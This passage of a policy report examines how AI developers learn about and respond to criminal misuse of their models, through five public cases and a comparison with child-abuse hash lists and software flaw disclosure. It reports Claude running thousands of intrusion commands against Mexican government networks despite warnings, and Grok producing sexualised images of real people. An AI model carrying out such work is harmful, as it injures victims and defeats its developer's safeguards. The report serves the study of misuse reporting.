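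After the letter, the AI minister asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether the police should see it, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). In October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and would be able to end chats in which a user fixates on violence. *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises that announcement without mentioning Tumbler Ridge, so a link between the case and these changes is plausible but unconfirmed.

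### The cloned voice of a president

The oldest of the five cases is also the most complete. A few days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of residents got a phone call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, encouraging them to skip the vote (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024).

Journalists soon concluded that the voice was artificial, but some thought nobody would be able to tell which program had made it. Pindrop, which sells software for detecting voice fraud, analyzed a 39-second recording. Its software reduced the recording to telephone quality, cut it into 155 quarter-second pieces, and compared its traits with those of 122 speech generators, according to *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* by Pindrop's chief executive, Balasubramaniyan (2024). The software put the likelihood that the voice came from ElevenLabs, or from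 a system with similar components, at 99%. Pindrop then tried ElevenLabs's own detection tool, which gave a probability of 84%.

Both percentages come from companies' own tools, and "similar components" could mean that a different product made the recording. ElevenLabs could check by searching its own records for the recording. According to an unnamed source in Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024), the company learned of Pindrop's findings in the week of the primary, traced the recording to a user and suspended the account. So a specialist can sometimes trace phone audio if somebody has recorded the call.

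ElevenLabs acted within days, but the FCC (2024), the American communications regulator, did not fine Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, until September. The fine was $6 million. Kramer had allegedly hired a street magician from Louisiana to make the recording. A regulator has to give the accused a chance to respond before it imposes a fine, whereas a company can close an account as soon as it finds a breach of its terms.

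In February 2024, ElevenLabs also introduced "no-go voices", a safeguard meant to stop users from cloning the voices of candidates for president or prime minister, starting with the United States and Britain. GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking* presents this as a response to the robocall. But the safeguard was part of the company's preparations for that year's elections, so ElevenLabs might have added something similar without the robocall, though perhaps later.

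Outside testers later found that the check worked, within limits. *Attack of the Voice Clones* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2024) describes attempts to clone politicians' voices with several tools in the spring of 2024. Only ElevenLabs recognised and blocked the American and British politicians, and it failed to block major politicians from the European Union. Two of its competitors, Speechify and PlayHT, produced convincing clones in all 40 of their test runs. One company had evidently learned from the robocall, but little had changed at the others, so another consultant could have done the same with a different product.

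ElevenLabs has since extended the check to public officials, celebrities and other widely recognised people. It now says it refines the check using user reports and "external intelligence", which at least gives outsiders a recognised part in the process. By July 2024 it had also arranged to use tools from Reality Defender, a deepfake detection company, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Hot AI Startup Tied to Fake Biden Robocall Aims to Combat Misuse* (2024).

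A list of famous voices doesn't protect a family from a scammer who clones their grandson's voice. Pindrop had recommended that voice generators include a check that a real person has agreed to have their voice cloned. ElevenLabs compares an uploaded sample with a live recording of the user reading a text aloud, which might stop a stranger from cloning the grandson's voice. However, nobody has publicly connected this check to Pindrop's advice, and the published accounts don't mention any reply from ElevenLabs to Pindrop. Pindrop could have learned of the suspension from the news.

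### The intrusions into Mexican government systems

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, discovered its case without help from the victims. Its researchers were trying out new ways to observe hackers online when they found publicly accessible records of several attacks. One set included long conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government networks.

A Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal (2026) reports that the intruder began in December 2025 and took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Claude warned the user about malicious intent and sometimes refused, but it also carried out thousands of commands on government computers. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* summarises Gambit's full report, which attributes about three-quarters of the remote commands to Claude.

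Reports from victims alone might not have revealed the crime. Mexico's national electoral institute, one of the bodies that Gambit named, said it hadn't found any breach in recent months, and the state government of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. Some of these denials may be correct, since Gambit was working from the intruder's records and not from the victims' networks. But each developer could check the conversations against its own logs, whether or not any agency admitted a breach.

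Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. The intruder had also used ChatGPT, and OpenAI banned those accounts too. Gambit reported that ChatGPT had advised the intruder on moving through the networks and on the chances of detection, but OpenAI said its tools had refused the requests that broke its policies. Outside records are useful in a dispute like this because a developer that believes its model refused has less reason to look for a fault.

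OpenAI told Bloomberg that it valued "the outreach from Gambit Security". This is the only one of the five cases in which a developer publicly thanked an outsider for a report, and the statement confirms that Gambit contacted the company directly. The news reports don't give the date of that contact. The bans became public on February 25, 2026, about two months after the intrusions began, so the companies may have acted within a day of hearing from Gambit or taken several weeks.

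The effect on safeguards is much less clear. An Anthropic representative said that the company feeds examples of malicious activity back into Claude, and that Claude Opus 4.6, then a new model, included "probes" that can disrupt misuse. The representative described both as general practice and didn't connect either to Gambit's report. The Mexican conversations may well have helped make Claude harder to misuse in this way, but outsiders can't confirm it.

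A count based on threat reports can miss cases like this one, in which an outside lead contributed to bans at two developers. VPN Central's writer looked on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites for a post about the Mexican intrusions and couldn't find one. The public knows about the case mainly because Gambit went to the press.

National CERTs had no visible part in passing Gambit's findings to the developers. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national CERT, summarised the findings for its readers in *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026), a week after they appeared. That was a sensible way to warn organisations that might be targeted next, but the developers had already banned the accounts.

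### Sexualised images made with Grok

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Some of the pictures showed children. Elon Musk controls both X and xAI. Grok had its own account on X, and people could see it being used to create and share the pictures, so identifying the model didn't require a forensic examiner.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that takes reports of child abuse imagery from the public, had been receiving reports about Grok for days. *Illegal child abuse material generated by X's artificial intelligence Grok* (Carroll, 2026) reports that none of the initial images were illegal. The IWF's analysts then found pictures of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark web forum, whose users boasted of making them with Grok. Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk's Grok, Watchdog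 Says* (2026) reports that the IWF judged these pictures clearly illegal, unlike any Grok images it had found on X.

The evidence against Grok was a little weaker for the forum pictures because it rested at least partly on offenders' own claims. In The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026), the head of the IWF's hotline cautiously described imagery that "appears to have been created using the tool". xAI might have been able to check this from the original files. The press reports don't mention whether the IWF contacted xAI, and the IWF's established role is to flag such material to the police.

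The regulators' actions are much better documented. On January 5, 2026, Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, contacted X and gave it until January 9 to explain how it was protecting users (Ofcom, 2026). X and xAI both replied by the deadline. Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on January 12. If it finds that X broke the law, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to have the site blocked in Britain.

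Late on January 14, nine days after Ofcom's first message, xAI restricted image editing for all Grok users. Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026) attributes the change to concerns among regulators around the world. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had also written to X and xAI by January 7, and newspapers covered the story every day. There is no good way to tell how much each contributed, but together they changed the model's behaviour in less time than most police forces would have needed to complete a case file on one victim.

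The fix was incomplete. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites reports that Grok could still generate images of real people in swimwear in Britain, France and Belgium on the morning after the announcement. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Grok had still been producing sexualised images on request, even when users said the people shown hadn't consented. The article doesn't date those tests, so they may have been run on an earlier version.

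Ofcom also had less power over the developer than the result suggests. British law covers X because users share material with each other there. In a February update, Ofcom (2026) said it couldn't investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images, because the law generally doesn't cover pictures that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet. Its threat against X probably influenced Grok's developer because the same man controls both. If the pictures had come from an unrelated company's generator, Ofcom could have pressed X to remove them but would have had little leverage over the generator's developer.

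Unlike Carol's detective, a regulator can require companies to answer its questions. Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information, which firms can be fined for ignoring. While studying the replies, it found that some users who hadn't verified their age could still see pornography on X. It told the company, which made immediate changes, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Here an outsider found a fault, reported it and learned the result, although the fault concerned age checks and had no direct connection to Grok.

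The public sees much less of this. Ofcom refused a freedom of information request about X's reply, citing an exemption that doesn't allow for a public interest test. In October 2026, nine months after xAI's restrictions, the investigation was still open and Ofcom hadn't decided whether X had broken the law.

### A malware notice with no known response

Ukraine's national CERT had more precise evidence than most people who complained about Grok. On July 10, 2025, it learned that government bodies were receiving emails from someone posing as a ministry representative. The attachment contained LAMEHUG, malware that gets its commands from Alibaba's Qwen model through Hugging Face. It copies documents from the victim's computer and sends them to the attacker.

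CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025) names the host and the exact version of the model, Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. CERT-UA published this on July 17, a week after the first report. In that week, the incident responder noticed the AI, identified the model and made the details public, which are the steps at which Carol's case failed.

What happened next isn't publicly known. The notice doesn't mention any contact with Hugging Face or Alibaba, and neither company is known to have announced a response. Of the two, only Hugging Face, as the host, could have looked for the accounts behind the requests, closed them and watched for similar prompts.

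On July 28, SSSCIP, the agency that oversees CERT-UA, published an English summary of the notice, *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025). It says that LAMEHUG uses a language model but leaves out the names of the model and the host. Someone on Hugging Face's security team who read only the English version would have had no reason to think it concerned their company.

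Hugging Face may still have acted. CERT-UA would have good reasons to keep a conversation with an American company private, because it suspects APT28, a hacking group that the Ukrainian government says Russian special services control. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, describes the malware as the first known to query hosted language models as part of an attack. The entry, which appeared nine months after the notice, helps defenders recognise the malware but doesn't record whether anyone cut off the attacker's access.

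### Why developers responded to some cases

An identifiable AI product seems almost essential for getting a response from a developer, but CERT-UA had one and no response is known. Without one, it is unclear which developer should receive the report. In the week before Gambit's announcement, Amazon's researchers described hackers who had used widely available AI tools to help break into more than 600 firewall devices. The news report of that case doesn't name the tools, so a developer reading it couldn't have told whether the hackers were its own customers.

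Publicity gave OpenAI the name of the Tumbler Ridge attacker. It also gave Anthropic, OpenAI and ElevenLabs a reason to tell reporters what they had done, or at least to let reporters find out. The LAMEHUG notice was just as public, but it appeared on a government website for security specialists, and a technical notice puts less pressure on a company than a call from a Bloomberg reporter.

Some of those who report AI-enabled crime also gain more from publicity than others. Pindrop sells deepfake detection, which the robocall case helped advertise. Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. These motives don't make the evidence wrong, and the developers' bans support both companies' findings. But a bank gains nothing from telling newspapers that its customer lost $38,000, and a detective who publicizes the case may alert the suspect. Police and fraud teams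 therefore have less reason to seek publicity, the route that worked for Pindrop and Gambit.

A private contact can avoid this problem, as WhatsApp's tip about the Poipet network did. Gambit's outreach to OpenAI suggests that a company doesn't need to be as large as Meta to reach a developer, although a start-up with former military intelligence officers and well-known investors probably has an easier time than a police department in Ohio. The contacts that OpenAI promised Canada could help ordinary police at little expense, if officers can also use them to report fraud.

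Threats from governments produced the broadest promises and changes. OpenAI's letter came two days after a meeting with ministers who were talking about new laws, and xAI restricted image editing two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. A company under that much pressure may announce a fix before it works properly. Governments also reserve this kind of attention for harms that shock the public, such as eight deaths or sexualised images of children. A thousand separate romance scams probably won't get it, even if the losses run to tens of millions of dollars.

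The type of misuse also affects how a developer can respond. ElevenLabs could draw up a list of voices, and xAI could restrict what Grok does to photographs of real people. Each company could explain its rule in one sentence, and outsiders could test it. There is no such rule for the Mexican case, because honest security testers need much of the same help that the intruder wanted. There is also none for the translations that romance scammers ask for. In these two cases, developers have to change how they monitor accounts, and outsiders can't easily see whether they have.

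Carol's detective has none of these advantages, but a national fraud unit could create some of them. Like the taskforce proposed for Britain, it could take a batch of similar cases to a developer, and it could announce six months later whether the company had replied. The announcement would add a modest risk of embarrassment for the company without exposing any victim or warning the scammers during the investigation.

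### What five public cases can't show

No private report from police or a bank is known to have led to a developer's response in any of the five cases. As with OpenAI's eleven published cases, this is weak evidence that such reports are rare, because a collection of public cases would miss private reports.

The cases can't provide a success rate either. Journalists followed four of them because the victims or the harm were unusual: a president, a national tax authority, murdered people, and women and children whose pictures spread across a social network. An ordinary fraud victim like Carol would get less attention from a developer and the press, so the response rate for such cases is probably lower, by an unknown amount.

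Proving that a report caused a change is also difficult. ElevenLabs was preparing for an election year, OpenAI was already revising its referral criteria, and Anthropic was developing its probes before it publicly discussed the Mexican intrusions. Separating a report's effect from the company's existing plans would require internal records showing when staff proposed the change and what reason they gave. A company could publish these details for a few old cases without helping offenders.

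| Case | Who noticed | How the developer learned | Time to a response | Account | Safeguard | Did the reporter hear back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden robocall, January 2024 | Journalists, then Pindrop | Pindrop's findings | Days | ElevenLabs suspended it | Block on cloning candidates' voices, the next month | No reply known, but the press reported the suspension |
| LAMEHUG, July 2025 | CERT-UA | No contact known | No response known | Unknown | None known | Unknown |
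| Mexican government systems, from December 2025 | Gambit Security | Gambit contacted OpenAI; Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings | At most about two months from the first intrusion | Anthropic and OpenAI banned the accounts | General improvements, with no confirmed link to the case | Yes, OpenAI thanked Gambit publicly |
| Grok images, January 2026 | Users of X, the press and the IWF | Public posts and regulators' letters | Nine days from Ofcom's first message | Unknown | Limits on image editing, incomplete at first | Ofcom did; unknown for the IWF |
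| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | OpenAI flagged the first account itself | The attacker's name became public, which led to the second account | Within the month | OpenAI had banned the first and gave police the second | Promised better detection of returning users | Police received the account; ministers received a letter |

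## Comparison with child abuse imagery and software flaws

CERT-UA published the exact name of the model that LAMEHUG used, but it is still unclear whether anyone at Hugging Face acted on the notice. If CERT-UA had found a flaw in Hugging Face's software, it could have followed a routine that security researchers have used for decades, and the company would probably have published a fix. People who find child abuse imagery also have an established way to reach the companies that host it. Neither system was designed for AI-enabled crime, but AI developers already take part in both.

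### How an image becomes a fingerprint

In Britain, the IWF's analysts decide which of the images reported to them are illegal. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation, has run a similar service called the CyberTipline since 1998.

Once analysts have confirmed that an image is child abuse imagery, software calculates a hash from it, a string of characters that identifies the file. A company can use the hash to search for the image on its own service without receiving a copy. The simplest hashes change completely if an offender alters one pixel. Perceptual hashes, such as those from Microsoft's PhotoDNA, change only slightly when someone resizes or compresses a picture, so the company has to decide how close two hashes must be to count as a match. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent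 pictures.

According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list for companies. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. American companies must report child abuse material once they become aware of it, but they can choose whether to use the list to look for it. In Britain, Ofcom's new rules go further by extending hash matching to more sites and requiring large platforms to look for abuse images that nobody has hashed yet, though only in publicly shared content. The rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them, according to Martin (2026) in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*.

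Hash lists let people use each other's work without contacting each other. British police put the abuse images they find during investigations into a national database. According to the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a border officer can check a traveller's phone against that database in about 15 seconds.

An AI developer can use a hash list to remove known abuse images from its training data, as Amazon does, and to check pictures that users upload with their prompts. OpenAI says it reports all the child abuse material it finds, including uploads and requests, and it sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. Hashes are much less useful for a model's outputs, because a newly generated picture isn't on any list until somebody finds it and an analyst confirms it.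 Developers instead have to block the request or use software that estimates whether a new picture shows abuse.

NCMEC also contacts companies about particular images. In 2025 it sent more than 172,000 notices asking companies to review and remove material, and removal took an average of 2.6 days. Its staff track each case and send further notices until the company deals with it. Amazon received 676 notifications from NCMEC and other hotlines that year, confirmed that 595 concerned child abuse material, and acted in an average of 1.22 days. If Carol's detective could send Daniel's photographs to a developer this way, she would know within a week whether anyone had looked at them.

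### Why 1.5 million AI reports became 400,000

NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (September 2025) announced that AI-related reports had risen from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. About 380,000 of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, and Stanford CIS later noted that none of those concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had scanned public web data that it planned to use for training, and its software had flagged apparent matches with known images of real children.

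The full-year total was 1.5 million reports, 1.1 million of them from Amazon. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) says that Amazon's reports "contained no actionable information". Amazon told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC about this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024. It had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

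People at Amazon reviewed the 1,098,047 flagged items and found that 4,376 showed child abuse. The other 99.6% were false positives. In April 2026, Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that it had retracted those 1,093,671 reports.

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page now gives a 2025 total of "more than 400,000". NCMEC doesn't explain the change there, but Amazon's retraction accounts for almost all of the difference. The remaining reports divide roughly as follows.

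| What the report described | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Someone used AI to alter or engage with an abuse file, with no text prompt included | More than 145,000 |
| Someone uploaded a file and used text prompts to try to generate abuse material | More than 30,000 |
| A company found abuse material in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Someone generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | More than 7,000 |
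| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |
| AI was involved, but the report didn't explain how | More than 200,000 |

In about half of the reports, then, NCMEC couldn't tell what the offender had used AI to do. A developer would find it hard to use those reports to improve a filter, and police might not have enough to start an investigation.

Counts by analysts who look at each image are smaller but easier to interpret. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The Home Office describes this as a 26,385% increase, which implies only 13 in 2024. The IWF also found more AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Even these counts depend partly on where the analysts looked.

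### What a legal duty does and doesn't achieve

A duty to report increases the number of reports. Online platforms already had to report child abuse imagery, and in 2024 Congress required them to report child sex trafficking too. They sent NCMEC 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the increase to the new law and thinks the higher figure gives a more realistic picture of the crime.

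A duty to report doesn't ensure that the reports are useful. More than 10% of the industry's reports in 2025 didn't contain enough information for NCMEC to work out where the offence had happened. NCMEC publicly named twelve companies that had this problem in more than half their reports. They included Amazon's AI division, xAI, the companion chatbot company Character.AI and Invoke AI, which makes image-generation software. By early 2026, NCMEC had seen significant improvements from Amazon and xAI.

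NCMEC's feedback probably helped, since Amazon called it "valuable" and promised more detail in future reports. Press coverage gave Amazon another reason to improve, so it is hard to tell how much the feedback achieved alone. NCMEC also deserves credit for naming Amazon even though the company has a seat on its board and gives it millions of dollars in computing credits. A body that passed police reports to AI developers might well need money from them too, and it would have to be just as willing to embarrass them.

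Adding a question to a form doesn't guarantee an answer either. Since October 2023, companies have been able to mark a file as AI-generated when they report it to NCMEC. By the end of 2025, they had marked just over 11,000 images and videos, while NCMEC's staff had labelled more than 158,000. Police officers might ignore a box asking which AI product was used just as often.

### Britain's law on testing models

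Making child abuse imagery is a crime in Britain whatever the reason, so a developer can't test its safeguards by asking its model to produce some. Most companies have had to use indirect methods, according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

Under section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a minister can make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The testers could check whether someone had made or adapted a model to create illegal material, or whether an ordinary model could create it. The government can attach conditions to each authorisation and can withdraw it. The press release announcing the plan, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names the IWF as a charity that could become a tester.

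Section 111 came into force on June 29, 2026, but it only allows the minister to make the regulations, which Parliament has to approve in draft. The government doesn't appear to have made any yet. A British developer that generated an abuse image as a test would still have no defence under this section. The same Act creates an offence of making or possessing an AI model adapted to produce abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offence had not come into force by August 2026.

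If the regulations come into force, the IWF's analysts could test a model before its release, using the methods they have seen offenders discuss. The developer would learn about any weakness they found before anyone had used it against a child, and the analysts could retest the model after the fix. The institute acknowledges that this won't be enough for open-weight models, because offenders can download a model that passed every test and retrain it on abuse images.

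Fraud investigators don't need a law like this, because asking a chatbot to write a love letter from an imaginary engineer isn't normally a crime. Researchers have already tested models on scenarios that police had checked. A detective could find out in about an hour how a chatbot responds to the requests that Daniel's operator probably made. But investigators lack someone assigned to do this and a contact at the company who expects the results.

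### How software companies learn about flaws

Security researchers call their routine coordinated disclosure. Suppose Priya discovers that her attacker got into the credit union through an unknown flaw in its file-transfer software. She and the software's maker would normally go through these steps:

1. Priya looks for the company's security contact, which many companies publish in a small file on their website called security.txt. If nobody answers, she can ask a neutral coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center, to find the right person.
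2. The company reproduces the flaw. It then assigns a CVE number, or another authorised organisation does so. Everyone who later discusses the flaw can use this number, so they know they mean the same one.
3. Priya and the company agree on a date for making the details public. The CERT Coordination Center's usual limit is 45 days after the first contact, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90.
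4. The company writes a fix, and Priya may test it.
5. The company releases the fix with a public notice that gives the CVE number and often thanks her by name.

Google's Project Zero calculated that companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Other people probably wait longer, because a report from Google gets more attention than one from a stranger. AI models now find so many flaws that the process of reporting and fixing them is under strain, which is why the American government set up Gold Eagle.

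Coordinated disclosure works fairly well even though companies mostly have no legal duty to take part. A company that ignores Priya knows that she can publish the flaw after the deadline and that its customers will then ask why they have no fix. The deadline also protects the company, because Priya agrees not to publish the flaw before then.

### Adapting disclosure to the misuse of models

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which Shayne Longpre wrote with a group of security, law and AI researchers, proposes a similar routine for AI. It recommends standard reports for flaws in AI systems and shared infrastructure for sending each report to everyone it affects. It also recommends that developers accept reports of a wide range of flaws and promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. Longpre's later survey suggests that developers have made limited progress toward this, since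 most of the company forms it covered accept only reports of vulnerabilities.

Priya's prompt would suit this arrangement well because a developer can send it to its own model, check whether it produces the same commands, make a change and test again. If the prompt had a tracking number, five developers could each report whether it worked on their models.

The deadline would cause more trouble, because if a developer did nothing for 90 days and Priya published the prompt, any criminal could copy it. Software researchers take a similar risk, but their deadline usually ends with a fix that customers can install. A developer may not be able to block a prompt completely, and it can't change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. It would be safer for Priya to publish only the date of her report and whether the developer had replied.

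Carol's case fits less well, but a tracking number could still help. A national fraud unit could describe the oil platform scam once, without naming any victim, and give the description a number. Fraud teams could add cases to it, and each developer could reply that it already detected the pattern, had changed its monitoring, or had decided not to act. If the scammers changed their story from oil platforms to army bases, the unit could update the description instead of writing a new one.

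### Adverse-event reporting

Reports of AI-enabled crime could also be handled like reports of drug side effects. A doctor who suspects that a drug has harmed a patient can tell the regulator without having to prove it. A single report may be weak evidence, but 300 reports of the same heart problem may lead the regulator to investigate or change the warning on the packet.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends something similar for AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had asked three academics to advise on how the state should govern AI. The report argues that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm, so governments need a way to find out what happens after companies release a model. Existing regulators could act on some of the problems reported, and reports of the others would show which powers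 regulators lack.

They also warn that governments will have to decide who must report and above what threshold, and that those thresholds may need to change as the technology does. Setting a threshold is difficult for romance fraud, where a minimum loss of $1 million would exclude Carol and nearly everyone like her, but a minimum of $1,000 might bring in too many reports to read.

Adverse-event reporting would be particularly useful at the first two of the seven steps. Carol's detective could report that somebody probably used AI to make the photographs, even if she couldn't prove it. Unlike a doctor reporting a drug's side effect, she wouldn't know which product was involved. A regulator could still notice that 400 detectives had described the same kind of photograph and ask several developers to examine a sample. This would work only if the regulator passed the reports on to developers.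 Current AI laws mostly require developers to report incidents to governments, and in a new system the information could easily stop there too.

### Which features already exist for AI-enabled crime

| Feature | Child abuse imagery | Software flaws | AI-enabled fraud | AI-enabled cybercrime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Yes, American companies must report what they find, but using the hash list is voluntary | Mostly no | No duty to tell developers | No duty to tell developers |
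| Neutral intermediary | Yes, NCMEC and the IWF | Yes, such as the CERT Coordination Center | Partly, the Global Signal Exchange has some developers as members | Partly, but none clearly passes misuse reports to developers |
| Standard format | Yes, hashes and a common report form | Yes, CVE numbers | Partly, for websites and contact details but not for how a scammer used AI | Partly, for malware and internet addresses but not clearly for prompts |
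| Named recipient | Yes, for companies that work with the hotlines | Usually, a published security contact | Partly, companies have promised channels for police | Partly, but a security team may reject misuse as out of scope |
| Deadline | Not in NCMEC's notices, though it keeps sending them | Yes, by custom, often 45 or 90 days | No | No |
| Feedback | Yes, NCMEC tracks removals and criticises poor reports | Yes, a fix and a public notice | Rarely, though the Global Signal Exchange has plans for it | Sometimes, as when OpenAI thanked Gambit |

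Neither established system has all six features. The system for reporting software flaws works mostly without a legal duty, and NCMEC has no fixed deadline but gets images removed in less than three days on average. Both have a neutral intermediary, a standard format, a known recipient and some feedback. Two systems are too few to prove that these four features matter most, but police, banks and developers could set them up for AI-enabled crime without waiting for a new law.

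A legal deadline could still help with companies that don't cooperate. Since June 29, 2026, British law has required social media and search services to take down intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report from the person shown or someone acting for them. A valid report must include contact details and enough information to find the image. The company must also remove any copies it identifies, so the victim doesn't have to report each one. A developer could meet a similar deadline for reviewing an account, though probably not for retraining a model.

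### Where the comparison breaks down

Child abuse images are illegal wherever they appear, so a company that finds a true match can remove the picture without knowing who sent it or why. Daniel's messages are different because a sentence like "I can't stop thinking about you" can be innocent. A hash of that sentence would match thousands of honest letters, and it would miss Daniel's next version if he changed a few words. Developers can look for longer patterns across a conversation, but they will always be less certain of the result than an analyst is of a confirmed image.

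Misuse also has no single fix. When a software company corrects a faulty line of code, Priya can repeat her attack and see that it fails. A developer that learns about romance scams might ban some accounts, watch for people who write to many victims at once, and limit how many photographs a new user can make of the same invented face. Each measure may reduce scams without stopping them. The detective can't run one test to check whether her report helped, and the developer might need months of data to find out.

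Hash lists suit some parts of a scam better than others. Scammers often send the same photographs to many victims, so a fraud unit could collect them, calculate perceptual hashes and share the list with dating sites and AI developers. An image-generation company that had kept hashes of its outputs could search them for the pictures of Daniel. A company that turns still pictures into video could check new uploads against the list.

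The people who ran such a list would have to treat matches more carefully than NCMEC does. Many scammers steal their pictures from real people, and a man whose holiday photographs were used in a romance scam might upload the same ones to make a birthday card. A match should therefore lead someone to review the account, not close it automatically. The man might be glad to hear about the match, since he may not know that scammers are using his photographs.
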